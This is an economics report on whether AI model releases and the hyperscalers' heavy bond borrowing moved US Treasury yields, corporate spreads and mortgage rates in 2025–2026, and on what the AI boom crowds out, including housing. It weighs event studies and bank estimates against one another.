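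Andrews and Farboodi tested this idea with credit default swaps, which insure investors against a default by the US government. If AI news made the debt safer, the insurance should get cheaper, but its price hardly moved. However, thetwocents attributes almost all of the effect to lower expected inflation, a lower term premium and the value investors place on Treasuries' safety and ease of sale. None of these is default risk, so the test does not settle whether the explanation is right. If it is, AI news could lower Treasury yields without lowering the natural rate.

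Lower expected inflation by itself explains little of the fall in yields. If investors had only concluded that AI would hold prices down, yields on inflation-protected bonds would have barely moved. But in the windows that Christensen and Rudebusch use, the 10-year inflation-protected yield fell by about 97 basis points, almost exactly as much as the ordinary yield. Investors may still have thought that lower inflation would let the Fed hold real rates down, as Warsh argues, but surveys of professional forecasters show no such fall in expected inflation.

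Yields could also have fallen because the models disappointed. PIMCO points out that investors price in a model before its release, so the move on the day shows only whether it was better or worse than they had expected. Suppose that hopes for AI add 10 basis points to yields in the months before a release, and yields then fall by 3 because the model is worse than hoped. AI would have raised yields by 7 basis points overall, but an event study would show a fall of 3.

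The evidence is mostly against this explanation. Andrews and Farboodi find the falls around releases that brought forecasts of general AI closer, where disappointment is least likely. The explanation also requires investors to have been too hopeful before most releases for three years without learning from it. But Björkegren did not find the same split, which leaves some doubt, and the forecasts on a forecasting website may not match bond traders' expectations.

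### Problems with release dates

In the first study, yields begin to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Andrews and Farboodi attribute this to leaks, since some outsiders see models early. METR, which tests AI systems, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. But a handful of testers seems too few to move the Treasury market, and a fall that starts two or three weeks early could just as well come from something unrelated to AI.

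Christensen and Rudebusch prefer short windows because other economic news contaminates long ones, and they argue that investors with money at stake have every reason to react quickly. But a short window can miss a delayed reaction. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and investors reacted a week later, when Nvidia lost a record $589 billion of market value in a day. A three-day window around the release would miss that reaction.

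The windows around the releases also overlap. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but the period from November 2022 to December 2025 contained only about 800 trading days. More than half of the releases came in 2025, leaving hardly any days that year without AI news for comparison. The calculation can separate the releases' effects only by assuming that they are equal and add up.

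Other news also came out during the windows. OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, when investors were rushing into Treasuries. xAI released Grok 1 on 3 November 2023, the day of a weak American jobs report, and Andrews and Farboodi date Grok 1.5 to 15 May 2024, the day of a mild inflation report. Yields fell on both days for reasons unrelated to xAI.

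Economists do not agree on the dates of AI model releases. Björkegren dates Grok 1.5 to 28 March 2024, when xAI announced it. Andrews and Farboodi date Google's Gemini 2.0 to 30 January 2025, but Christensen and Rudebusch changed this to 11 December 2024. An earlier draft by Andrews and Farboodi covered only releases from 2023 and 2024 and included DeepSeek, which the current version leaves out of its main sample.

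Andrews and Farboodi checked for many of these problems. They left out every combination of one, two or three releases, controlled for economic surprises and market volatility, and drew their random dates from days with Fed meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions. Yields still fell around the good-news releases each time, although the result sometimes lost significance when they left out two or three dates. These checks make it unlikely that a single coincidence explains the falls, but the number of releases is still small. The fall in yields around closed-model releases is probably real, but its cause and lasting effect are much less certain.

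The windows also leave out most AI news. Christensen and Rudebusch, whose windows cover 75 of 1,431 trading days (about 5%), acknowledge that investors may learn about AI more gradually, through company earnings calls, rumours and seeing people use it. If AI had pushed yields up by 0.2 basis points on each ordinary trading day after ChatGPT's release, it would have added more than a percentage point by the end of 2025, and the rise would not show up in an event study of releases.

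The samples also end before most of the debt-financed phase of the boom. Christensen and Rudebusch's sample stops on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown, and the last release in Andrews and Farboodi's is from 11 December 2025. The hyperscalers began to sell bonds on a large scale only that autumn, so these studies cannot show what moved yields in 2026, when the 10-year Treasury yield went above 5%. Investors also learn little from a new model about how much Meta or Oracle will borrow, so a test of how that borrowing affects yields has to use the days when companies announced bond sales.

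## Hyperscaler borrowing and government bond yields

Over the past decade the hyperscalers spent on average about 40% of the cash from their operations on buildings and equipment. In 2026 they may spend nearly all of it, according to UBS estimates reported by the news site Catenaa. A company that spends all of this cash has none left to save and has to borrow or sell new shares to pay for anything else, such as dividends and share buybacks.

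Debt was the obvious choice because interest, unlike dividends, is tax-deductible, and because most of these companies owed very little. Meta's debt in mid-2025 was about half its yearly earnings, according to figures from the ratings agency Moody's cited by the columnist Mike Dolan. Shareholders were more worried than lenders. Meta's shares fell 11% in one day that autumn, when some analysts thought its spending might soon exceed the cash it brought in, but the company had no trouble selling a very large bond.

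### Bonds in dollars and other currencies

The five main hyperscalers sold $121 billion of US corporate bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year between 2020 and 2024. Roytburg (2026) cites these Bank of America figures in *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*.

Totals for 2026 are higher, but they vary with the borrowers and currencies that analysts count. The same five companies sold about $160 billion of dollar bonds in the first nine months, according to an analysis by the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO) reported in Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026). Wealth Professional's *AI just sold more bonds in eight months than in all of 2025* reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta alone had sold almost $220 billion in about eight months, a larger total that presumably includes bonds in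 other currencies. Morgan Stanley counts AI-related debt worldwide, from many more borrowers, and forecasts about $570 billion for the year.

Hyperscalers have sold unusually large amounts of bonds outside the United States. Amazon sold the largest corporate bond ever in euros, worth €14.5 billion, and the European Central Bank reports that Amazon and Alphabet have been the largest non-financial issuers in the euro area's bond market in 2026. Alphabet also sold a 100-year bond in sterling. Karoui explains in *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*, a note for PIMCO, that investors do not want too much of their money in a few companies. Selling in several currencies lets a hyperscaler reach funds that do not already hold its debt.

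### Debt that stays off the balance sheet

Some of the borrowing does not appear in the hyperscalers' accounts. It often comes from private credit, meaning loans that investment funds make directly to companies. The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes a common arrangement:

1. A hyperscaler and outside investors set up a separate company, in which the hyperscaler usually holds a minority stake.
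2. The new company borrows from private credit funds and other large investors, and builds or buys a data centre.
3. The hyperscaler signs a long lease or promises to buy the computing capacity. It may also guarantee some of the payments.
4. The rent repays the lenders. The hyperscaler reports it as a yearly running cost, and most of the debt stays off its balance sheet.

Developers that rent to hyperscalers borrow in a similar way. In November 2025, for example, about 20 banks arranged a loan of roughly $18 billion for a data centre campus in New Mexico that Oracle will occupy.

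Nobody knows the exact total of this hidden borrowing. Moody's estimated in February 2026 that the major hyperscalers had agreed to $662 billion of leases on projects that had not yet begun, according to CRE Daily's *Rising Treasury Yields Track Fed Policy, Not AI Spending*. Ma cites a broader tally of $1.65 trillion. Much of this is rent promised for future years, so it adds to the demand for savings only as developers borrow and build. The BIS calls the arrangements "shadow borrowing" and warns that trouble could spread through the banks that lend to the new companies, or through hyperscalers having to honour their guarantees.

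### How company bonds raise Treasury yields

When yields rise from 5% to 6%, a ten-year Treasury bond loses about 7% of its value and a 30-year bond about 14%. Analysts measure the total amount of duration in the market in ten-year equivalents, so $100 billion of 30-year bonds counts as roughly $200 billion of ten-year bonds.

Suppose Amazon sells $25 billion of long-term bonds.

1. An insurer buys some of them instead of the 30-year Treasuries it had planned to buy.
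2. The government's deficit has not changed, so the Treasury has to find another buyer, such as a fund that would rather hold short-term debt.
3. The fund agrees only if the long bond pays more, so the term premium rises.
4. Investors can swap one long Treasury for another, so yields rise on all of them, including those that were already in circulation.

The effect on Treasury yields depends on who buys the debt. Insurers and pension funds like long bonds because they have to make payments decades from now. Baird-Remba (2026), in *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?*, reports that they are turning to the tech companies' debt. Higher yields attract them. In August an Alphabet 30-year bond paid 6.4%, against 5.2% on a Treasury, according to Mark (2026), in *AI borrowing is getting so big it's pushing Treasury yields higher*. Funds that track an index of all high-grade American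 bonds buy hyperscaler debt automatically, because they hold each borrower's bonds in proportion to the amount outstanding. As that debt grows, a smaller share of each new dollar invested in these funds goes to Treasuries. Foreign investors are also shifting towards corporate bonds. Over the past year private buyers abroad added more US corporate bonds than Treasuries, by Yardeni's reading of the official data.

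Loans from private credit funds can have the same effect through interest rate swaps, contracts in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other a floating rate that follows short-term interest rates. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls explain in *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study, that private credit funds prefer to lend at floating rates, while data centre owners want fixed payments. The owner therefore takes a floating-rate loan and adds a swap in which it pays the fixed rate. The loan and swap together work like a long-term fixed-rate loan, and the other party to the swap holds the duration. Market participants told the Dallas economists that such swaps may have added $50 billion or more of duration, in ten-year equivalents, in the last quarter of 2025.

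Hyperscaler bonds also add duration to the market if they only replace bank bonds. Financial firms issued 38% of high-grade corporate bonds in 2025, but they generally prefer floating rates and use swaps to remove the duration. A ten-year bond issued by a bank therefore adds little duration to the market. If a hyperscaler issues the bond instead, the amount of corporate debt is the same but investors have more duration to hold.

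De Vere and colleagues looked in market prices for signs that AI borrowing was pushing up long-term Treasury yields. Extra duration from any source should raise 30-year Treasury yields relative to ten-year yields. Treasuries should become cheaper relative to swaps if the Treasury supplies the duration, and more expensive if companies do. They found that the gap between 30-year and ten-year yields had become more sensitive to the term premium on all three measures of the premium, while the gap between Treasury yields and swap rates had become less sensitive on two of them. This pattern fits AI borrowing, but it is weak evidence because bank regulation and Fed policy also affect swap rates.

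### The size of the new supply

The Treasury raised about $800 billion from ten-, 20- and 30-year bonds in the first nine months of 2026, five times as much as the hyperscalers' $160 billion. The hyperscalers' bonds had an average maturity of 16.5 years. The average for the Treasury's long bonds is probably similar, so the ratio would hardly change if AMRO weighted both by duration.

Other estimates of the ratio range much more widely:

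| Source | What it compares | AI borrowing relative to the Treasury's |
|---|---|---|
| De Vere and colleagues | Forecast for 2026, all Treasury maturities, in ten-year equivalents | about 12% |
| Newsroom America, from AMRO | Five hyperscalers' dollar bonds and Treasuries of ten years or more | about 20% |
| Mark, from the bank Nomura | Technology companies' borrowing and Treasury bond sales | 25% |
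| JPMorgan | AI companies' debt and new long-term Treasury borrowing | 68% |

The Dallas figure is low partly because it counts the Treasury's large sales of two- to seven-year notes, which AMRO leaves out. JPMorgan's figure, reported in *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing* (Tiarsmith, 2026), may subtract the old bonds that the Treasury repaid during the year and may cover many more companies. A ratio that subtracts repayments would better show how fast the stock of long-term debt is growing, since much of what the Treasury sells replaces maturing debt and the hyperscalers have little to replace.

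The Federal Reserve's bond purchases after 2008 give a rough guide to how much these amounts might move yields. The Fed's holdings grew by about $3.7 trillion between late 2008 and late 2014. By Bernanke's figures in the first section, the ten-year term premium fell by a total of about 1.1 percentage points on the days the Fed announced purchases, or about 3 basis points for each $100 billion. The American economy is now nearly twice as large as it was then, so $100 billion should be easier to absorb and may move yields only half as much.

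The table applies both rates and the Dallas economists' conversion, in which $300 billion of AI-related bonds equals up to $360 billion in ten-year equivalents. The last row uses an OECD scenario. The OECD reports that nine large technology companies plan $4.1 trillion of capital expenditure between 2026 and 2030, and the scenario assumes they sell bonds to pay for half of it.

| Borrowing | Ten-year equivalents | Rise in yield at 3 points per $100bn (basis points) | Rise at 1.5 points per $100bn |
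|---|---|---|---|
| A single $25 billion sale | $30 billion | 1 | 0.5 |
| Five hyperscalers' dollar bonds, January to September 2026 | $190 billion | 6 | 3 |
| AI-related high-grade bonds forecast for 2026 | $360 billion | 11 | 5 |
| Half of nine companies' spending, 2026–2030 | $2.5 trillion | 74 | 37 |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates. The Fed bought many mortgage bonds, which have less duration than ten-year Treasuries, so the effect per unit of duration may have been larger than 3 points. But investors were unusually nervous for part of that period and may have responded more strongly than they would now.

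The bonds sold so far would therefore have raised the ten-year yield by around 0.05 percentage points. But yields also respond to bond sales that investors expect. When the Fed announced its bond-buying plans, yields fell before it had made most of the purchases. If investors believe that the hyperscalers will borrow trillions of dollars by 2030, yields could already be several tenths of a percentage point higher. The estimate in the last row is probably still too high, because the companies will sell some of those bonds in other currencies or at short maturities.

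### Treasury yields in 2026

The ten-year Treasury yield rose by about 51 basis points in the three months after 27 February, the last business day before the Iran war began. In May, the 30-year yield reached its highest level since 2007, according to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026). Yields then fell back before the ten-year yield climbed to nearly 4.8% by early September, as Daily Maverick (2026) reported. It reached 5% in mid-September, when the Fed raised its policy rate by a quarter of a point to 3.75–4%.

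The 10-year Treasury yield fell from 5.29% to 4.94% in October, but was back at 5.06% by early December after a one-day jump of 13 basis points, according to Federal Reserve data in 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Climbs to 5.06%, Resetting Borrowing Costs* (2026).

At his press conference on 16 September, a reporter asked Warsh about the increase. Warsh said that hyperscalers were raising money in the market, that "the competition for capital is real" and that it "partly explains the increase in yields". He also mentioned stronger economic growth and the war, which had raised crude oil prices and raised the prices of refined fuels such as diesel even more. He said the list was incomplete. Roytburg points out that Warsh left out the federal deficit, which most bond investors blame for high long-term yields. Warsh believes that the Fed should leave budget policy to Congress, so the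 omission is weak evidence of what he thinks about the deficit's effect.

Warsh argued before he took office that AI would let the Fed lower its policy rate. That is compatible with his remark about borrowing, because companies are borrowing now and the lower inflation he expects would come later. The remark makes more sense as a statement about saving in an economy near full capacity, or about investors' willingness to hold long bonds. Roytburg instead takes it to mean that there is a fixed pool of money to lend, which is a mistaken idea.

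### Deficits, war and expected rate rises

PIMCO's Karoui thinks analysts have overstated AI's part in the rise in yields. He uses Christensen and Rudebusch's model to split the 51-basis-point rise up to 27 May into 38 points from higher expected short-term rates and 13 from a higher term premium. Investors expected the Fed to respond to inflation, which the war was pushing up. If the split is right, extra supply of long bonds can explain at most about a quarter of that rise.

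Karoui's calculation ends before the ten-year yield went above 5%, so it cannot show what caused the later increase. It also treats expected rate rises as separate from AI, although AI investment adds to growth and inflation, which gives the Fed a reason to raise rates. Warsh cited robust capital investment as a sign that the economy was strengthening. In another note, Karoui accepts that AI spending may be contributing to higher real rates, but sees little evidence that AI companies' bonds are crowding out Treasuries. That is reasonable, because companies could raise real rates by wanting to invest more than people save, even if they sold no long-term bonds.

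The federal deficit is on course to reach $2 trillion this fiscal year, about ten times the hyperscalers' dollar bond sales at their 2026 pace. TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* argues that hyperscaler bonds add to pressure on long-term yields but are not its source. It attributes more of the pressure to the deficit, stubborn inflation and Japanese investors, who used to buy long-term Treasuries almost regardless of price and can now earn attractive yields at home.

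The deficit is a better explanation for the level of yields than for their rise during 2026, since it was already close to $2 trillion in 2025. The war and the hyperscalers' heavy borrowing were newer. But the deficit may still have contributed to the rise, because investors can become more worried about a long-standing deficit, and higher interest rates make a given debt more expensive to service.

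Yields have also risen in most of the other G7 countries, as Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) notes. In August, British and German ten-year real yields were close to their highest in more than a decade. Higher oil prices and more government borrowing around the world would explain this more readily than an American budget problem. The hyperscalers' bond sales in euros and sterling may also have contributed a little.

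The timing of the largest moves also counts against bond supply as the main cause. The ten-year yield rose by almost half a percentage point between early September and its October high, then fell by a third of a point within weeks. News about inflation and the Fed can move yields this quickly, but companies' borrowing plans change more slowly. Yields also fell in October even though Alphabet confirmed late that month that it would spend much more in 2027.

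Wall Street's estimates of AI's part are few and hard to check. Bank of America thinks the surge in corporate bond sales, including those of AI companies, has added roughly 0.3 percentage points to the ten-year yield in 2026, according to Mark. High-grade companies sold about $1.7 trillion of bonds up to the end of July, 27% (about $360 billion) more than in the same months of 2025. Even if all the extra bonds had maturities as long as those of the AI companies' bonds, the Fed comparison implies a rise of 0.06 to 0.13 percentage points, less than half of Bank of America's estimate. Bank of America's figure could be right if investors are already allowing for years of heavy borrowing, but only part of that rise would be due to AI.

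Together, these calculations suggest that AI companies' bonds added between 0.05 and 0.3 percentage points to the ten-year yield in 2026, with the lower half of the range more likely. This excludes any effect AI investment had on yields through growth and inflation. National Mortgage News' *AI is driving up treasury yields* (2026) reported in August that many investors and analysts thought AI borrowing was playing a growing role in raising yields.

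### Yields on the days of bond sales

The most direct evidence comes from Leilei Lu and Fan (Dora) Xia, economists at AMRO, who examined how Treasury yields moved when the five hyperscalers announced new bonds. Their data run from January 2023 to October 2026 and include 14 sales. They excluded two sales that coincided with major economic news and two Microsoft deals that only exchanged old bonds for new ones.

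The ten-year yield rose by about 3.8 basis points more on announcement days than on other days. Lu and Xia divide the yield in two ways:

- Into a real yield and expected inflation. The real yield rose by about 3.1 points more than on other days, and the change in expected inflation was not statistically significant.
- Into a term premium and expected short-term rates. The term premium rose by about 2.5 points, and the change in expected short-term rates was not statistically significant.

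They conclude that investors want higher returns for holding long-term bonds and may also be learning how much investment the AI boom needs. They find little sign that bond sales led investors to expect higher inflation or a higher policy rate.

The ten-year yield typically moves by 5 or 6 basis points a day, so the average change over 14 random days would usually be within about 1.5 basis points of zero. An average of 3.8 basis points is unlikely to be pure chance, but it is surprisingly large. By the Fed comparison, a $25 billion sale should raise the yield by 1 basis point at most, and even the rise in the term premium is more than twice that.

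Expectations could explain the difference. When a company sells a very large bond, investors may conclude that it and its rivals will sell several more, and price in all of them. The sale can also reveal that the companies plan to spend more than investors expected, which would raise real yields by increasing the demand for savings.

Hedging is another possible reason. Banks that arrange a bond sale can lose money if yields rise before they have placed the bonds, so they protect themselves by selling Treasuries and buying them back later. Dolan reports that this hedging stirred the Treasury market when Meta sold its large bond in 2025. The effect of hedging should disappear within days, and Lu and Xia cite BIS research suggesting that the effect of a deal is short-lived. If so, it would be wrong to add up the effects of the 14 announcements and conclude that they raised yields by about 53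 basis points, a large part of the increase since 2023.

Companies also choose when to sell bonds, so announcement days are not random. A company that expects interest rates to rise will try to borrow first, and if yields then go up, the bond sale did not cause the rise. Companies also often borrow soon after they publish quarterly results, when investors are still digesting new spending plans. Both habits would make the effect of the bonds look larger than it is, while waiting for a calm day with strong demand would make it look smaller. Lu and Xia note that their figure could also be too low because investors often know about large deals in advance. Fourteen sales are too few to separate these influences.

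Government bond yields moved little on settlement days, when buyers pay for the hyperscalers' bonds. If a shortage of cash were pushing up yields, some of the rise should come on those days. This is another reason to doubt that borrowers compete for a fixed pool of money, although investors who know the settlement date could have adjusted earlier.

Lu and Xia study how hyperscalers' borrowing affects Treasury yields because those yields are the benchmark for borrowing costs across Asia. A rise of 4 basis points hardly matters to a government in the region, and they call the effect of any single deal modest. They worry more about a sharp fall in AI investment or investors' confidence, which could change asset prices around the world and disrupt Asian markets that had little to do with the boom. They recommend that Asian governments watch hyperscalers' borrowing alongside the Treasury's bond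 sales and the Fed's decisions.

Yields mostly fell around AI model releases, but those releases carried little news about borrowing, so the two sets of results are compatible.

### Higher spreads for the hyperscalers

A company's borrowing cost is the Treasury yield plus a spread, the extra yield investors want for lending to a company instead of the government. When companies sell a very large amount of bonds, either part can rise. Yardeni argued in August that spreads had barely widened because demand for AI companies' bonds was so strong, and that Treasury yields had to rise instead.

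Other evidence from the same summer contradicts him on spreads. Spreads on technology companies' bonds reached 89 basis points, wider than the average for high-grade companies, and Amazon paid about 120 basis points over Treasuries on a $25 billion sale, according to Mark. S&P Global, a ratings agency, had warned in July that investors were growing wary of how fast the companies' debts were rising.

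Karoui finds the clearest effect at long maturities. By late May hyperscalers had issued 13% of the year's ten-year dollar bonds from high-grade companies, but more than 30% of the 30-year bonds. The gap between their 30-year and ten-year spreads had widened compared with other non-financial companies, which means investors were charging them relatively more for longer borrowing.

MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) explains why this matters for the government. An investor who regards a hyperscaler's bond as almost as safe as a Treasury will easily switch from one to the other. As the spread widens, the two bonds become less alike and fewer investors will switch. MSCI, which compiles financial indices, adds that the amount of AI debt could still push up yields on every kind of bond. Wider spreads weaken Yardeni's argument but not the duration argument, because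 a 30-year Amazon bond exposes its owner to rising interest rates whatever the spread.

Karoui offers two reasons to think that investors still have room for more duration. Other companies have sold few 30-year bonds, so the hyperscalers' long bonds have partly replaced theirs. The average duration of the main American bond indices is also well below its peak after the pandemic. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because duration falls when yields rise, even if investors own the same bonds.

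Evidence from Treasury auctions is mixed. BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* reports that the ratio of bids to bonds on offer has softened at some auctions of long-term Treasuries, and says hyperscaler bonds "may be modestly affecting" demand. The Swiss bank Julius Baer, as summarised by Pound Sterling Live, finds that the auctions still go smoothly, although buyers are more sensitive to price than before.

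Hyperscalers may be unable to keep increasing their borrowing at the present pace. Banks limit how much they can lose on any one company, and buy credit default swaps, which insure against default, to stay under the limit. MSCI finds that the price of these swaps has risen by more than bond spreads for most hyperscalers, and thinks that banks may have little room for more hyperscaler business. If lenders rationed credit to the hyperscalers, the pressure on Treasury yields would ease, but the AI companies would have to give up some of their plans.

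## Which other borrowers and builders give way

Lenders have begun to charge the hyperscalers more, but so far the companies have paid and kept building. Other borrowers face the same rise in interest rates and are often much less able to afford it, mainly because their assets last longer.

### Servers and houses

A rise in interest rates increases the user cost of assets that wear out quickly by a smaller percentage than that of longer-lasting assets. The table extends the earlier comparison of railways and chips to houses and other assets, using a rise from 5% to 6%.

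| Asset | Value lost each year | Yearly cost at 5% | Yearly cost at 6% | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 20% | 25% | 26% | 4% |
| Whole data centre | 16% | 21% | 22% | 5% |
| Ordinary business capital | 10% | 15% | 16% | 7% |
| House | 2% | 7% | 8% | 14% |

The data centre row assumes that a quarter of the cost is a building that loses 3% of its value a year and the rest is equipment. House buyers may be even more sensitive to interest rates than the table suggests. Someone who expects house prices to rise by 3% a year will subtract that gain from the annual cost of owning, which leaves 4%, and a one-point rise in interest rates then increases that cost by a quarter.

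Construction falls by more than these percentages because each year's building adds little to the existing stock. Suppose people want about 1% less of an asset when its yearly cost rises by 1%. Companies that normally replace 20% of their servers and expand by 30% a year would buy 45 new servers for every 100 they own, instead of 50. People would want about 12% fewer homes, and builders normally put up homes equal to only about 1% of the housing stock each year, so they would have to stop work for about twelve years. The actual drop would probably be smaller because families need somewhere to live and cheaper land would absorb part of the shock, but even a 1% fall in the number of homes people want equals a year's construction.

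The hyperscalers have behaved as the calculation predicts. They sold $67 billion of bonds in the week before the American elections in early November, when the ten-year Treasury yield was about 5%, according to 凤凰网's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026), a Chinese report on Goldman Sachs research. Microsoft sold its first dollar bond since 2017. Oracle announced a limit on new financing that was meant to last four years, then used it all up in one morning five days later. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Goldman Sachs* (2026) reports that energy and physical constraints hold the technology giants back more than the cost of credit does.

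### Goldman Sachs's estimate

In August 2026, Rindels and Mericle made the most detailed estimate of crowding out. They put AI at about 10% of American business investment and 15% of equipment investment, and looked for other spending that had fallen because of it. 中金在线's *高盛研报：AI总投资近6000亿美元，拉动美国GDP约0.1个百分点* (2026) gives the fullest account of their method.

The first cuts came in technology companies' own budgets. Hyperscalers paid for much of their early AI spending by buying back fewer of their own shares. Buybacks are not investment, so this displaced no other project directly, though shareholders had less cash to put into other companies. Goldman assumes that AI spending eventually replaces a quarter of what the hyperscalers were spending on buildings and equipment in 2022, or about $20 billion over the past year.

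The hyperscalers' customers also have to find money for AI. In a survey of corporate technology spending, 89% of companies said AI took between 1% and 5% of their IT budget, and another 10% said it took 5% to 10%. About a third of the money was new, and the rest came from cuts elsewhere. Most of these cuts only moved spending from one bought-in service to another, which leaves GDP unchanged. Goldman therefore counts towards GDP only 20% of the $60 billion that customers will add to their AI spending in 2026.

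Data centres have grown to 9% of private non-residential construction, and to half or more in a few states. Contractors earn more than twice the gross margin on data centres that they earn on other projects, so they move crews and equipment to them. Yet Rindels and Mericle found almost no statistical link between increases in AI construction and falls in other commercial building. As a precaution, they still assumed that a quarter of the past year's increase in AI construction displaced other activity.

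Finally, they estimated that AI companies' bonds had raised other companies' borrowing costs by 0.05 percentage points.

| What AI displaces | Basis of the estimate | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' other investment | A quarter of 2022 spending, phased in | $20 billion |
| Customers' other technology spending | 20% of $60 billion | $12 billion |
| Other construction | 25% of $45 billion | $11 billion |
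| Other companies' investment | Borrowing costs up 0.05 points | $10 billion |

Goldman's total is about $50 billion, or 0.16% of GDP. That is far less than in the first section's example, where AI investment would displace other investment dollar for dollar if savers did not respond.

But the two shares that matter most, 20% and 25%, are assumptions. If every dollar of extra data centre construction displaced a dollar of other building, the construction figure would be $45 billion. If AI borrowing had raised interest rates by 0.3 points, as Bank of America's estimate would allow, the last figure would be about $60 billion. With both changes, the total would be around $135 billion, or 0.4% of GDP, a noticeable loss but less than a quarter of the $600 billion Goldman expects companies to invest in AI this year.

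### Is AI displacing housing?

Goldman's figure for the effect of higher interest rates covers only business investment. Home building is more exposed to higher rates, and its decline has offset the growth in AI spending, so total private investment has stayed flat as a share of GDP since 2018. Horwich reports that other construction has also shrunk, though by less. Rainey infers that data centres "squeezed out home building" in the third quarter of 2026.

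A flat total doesn't prove that one kind of investment pushed out another. Horwich offers two explanations. High interest rates, left over from the Fed's fight against inflation, lead people to postpone building, and AI companies may also be outbidding home builders for materials and funds.

The timing suggests AI did not start the housing slump, which began in 2022 as mortgage rates rose from their pandemic lows. Mortgage rates also did not rise steadily with AI spending. In late February 2026 the average 30-year rate dipped to 5.98%, its lowest since late 2022, according to The Vindicator's *Mortgage rate holds steady at 7.21%* (2026). By then computing infrastructure's share of GDP had about doubled.

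The Iran war pushed up oil prices and inflation. The mortgage rate reached 7.4% in October and was 7.21% in early December, up from 6.19% a year earlier. The monthly payment on a $400,000 loan has risen 14% since February, from about $2,390 to $2,720. Sales of existing homes fell in October to their slowest pace in more than 16 years.

AI companies' bonds probably explain only a small part of this increase. If they added between 0.05 and 0.3 percentage points to the ten-year yield, as the evidence in the previous section suggests, and lenders passed all of it on, the bonds account for between $13 and $80 of the extra $325 a month.

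AI also affects mortgage rates through the Fed. Goldman estimates that AI investment adds only about 0.5% of GDP to demand for American output, because most of the $600 billion is spent on imports or on items that the statistics don't count as investment. If saving and investment respond as in the middle row of the first section's table, real interest rates would have to rise by about 0.3 points to offset that extra demand. Including extra spending by shareholders, which Knightley puts at 0.4% of GDP, the rise would be about 0.5 points.

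Neil Dutta of Renaissance Macro Research described this channel early on in Ma's *Massive AI spending has a ‘crowding out’ effect* (2025). He argued that rising investment lifts share prices, which makes borrowing and spending easier and keeps interest rates up. Recent movements in mortgage rates fit his account. Mortgage News Daily's *Mortgage Rates Jump Higher* (2026) reports that rates followed oil for much of 2026, but have tracked the stock market more closely since about October and rose every day after shares began to recover on 25 November. Good economic news can raise both shares and interest rates, though, so the pattern is only suggestive.

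The effects through the Fed and through bond sales partly overlap, because expensive long-term credit slows spending and reduces the Fed's need to restrain it. Together they may have raised mortgage rates by 0.3 to 0.7 points. If so, the rate without the AI boom would be between 6.5% and 6.9%. That would help buyers but would hardly end the housing slump, because home sales were already at a 30-year low in 2025, when mortgage rates ended the year near 6.2%.

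Interest rates do not fully explain the decline in housing construction either. Construction has fallen in six of the last seven quarters, according to Baker, even though mortgage rates were falling for much of that time. High home prices and the deportation of construction workers may also have held builders back.

Housing vacancy rates rose in the third quarter. They should have fallen if data centres were taking so many builders that too few homes were going up. *Residential Investment Nowcasted Down* (Chinn, 2026) reports that building permits, which depend on how many homes builders expect to sell, fell by 7.4% in October. Both suggest that demand from buyers is weak.

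Goldman's economists think some of the causation also runs the other way, with weak home building freeing resources for data centres. In *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management, who calls weak housing a "silver lining" for markets because it holds down growth and inflation during the AI boom. If mortgage rates fell and home building recovered, it would compete much harder with data centres for resources, which Horwich notes would put more upward pressure on interest rates.

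Evidence from other countries is mildly reassuring. In their July bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues split countries by an index of how ready they were for AI in 2023. Business investment has since grown faster in the better-prepared countries. Total investment has also been higher there, which suggests that the extra business investment didn't come at the expense of housing or public works. But the index measures readiness for AI, not AI investment, and well-prepared countries may invest more for other reasons. The data on total investment also stop at the end of 2025. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the United States in 2026, where AI investment is large and interest rates have risen sharply.

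AI is a secondary cause of the housing slump, but its influence may be growing, since forecasters expect home building to fall further while AI spending rises. Goldman expects housing investment to shrink at an annual rate of 5% in the fourth quarter and business investment to grow at 8.2%. In mid-November the Atlanta Fed's running estimate was that housing investment would fall by 7.9%, taking 0.29 percentage points off GDP growth. Young people hoping to buy a first home are among the main losers. The American homeownership rate has slipped from 66% in 2022 to 65.2%, and Kelly says the recent decline has been much sharper among people under 35.

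### Companies that borrow

AI borrowing has hardly crowded out large, creditworthy companies. According to 凤凰网's *事关AI支出激增影响，高盛：多头和空头都判断错了* (2026), AI companies sold nearly a quarter of new investment-grade bonds (those of borrowers with good credit ratings), yet other companies' spreads over Treasuries were close to record lows in August.

Investors have since become choosier, but mainly about AI companies. BNN Bloomberg's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reports that in September buyers were cautious about AI companies' bonds but bid eagerly for those of banks and industrial firms. In early November, AI companies had to offer yields on new bonds about 0.18 percentage points above those on comparable existing bonds, while the gap for other borrowers was less than 0.07 points. The average gap for AI companies since the beginning of 2025 had been about 0.08 points.

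Companies outside AI have also raised more from bonds. AI firms raised $79 billion from bonds in 2023 and $243 billion in 2025, according to OECD figures that Aldasoro and colleagues cite. Total bond sales by non-financial companies rose over those years from about $2.1 trillion to $3.0 trillion, so sales by all the other companies grew by more than a third. Some of the new bonds replaced old ones that had come due, but the increase still makes a serious shortage of credit for established firms seem unlikely. Higher Treasury yields do raise these firms' borrowing costs, as they do for other borrowers.

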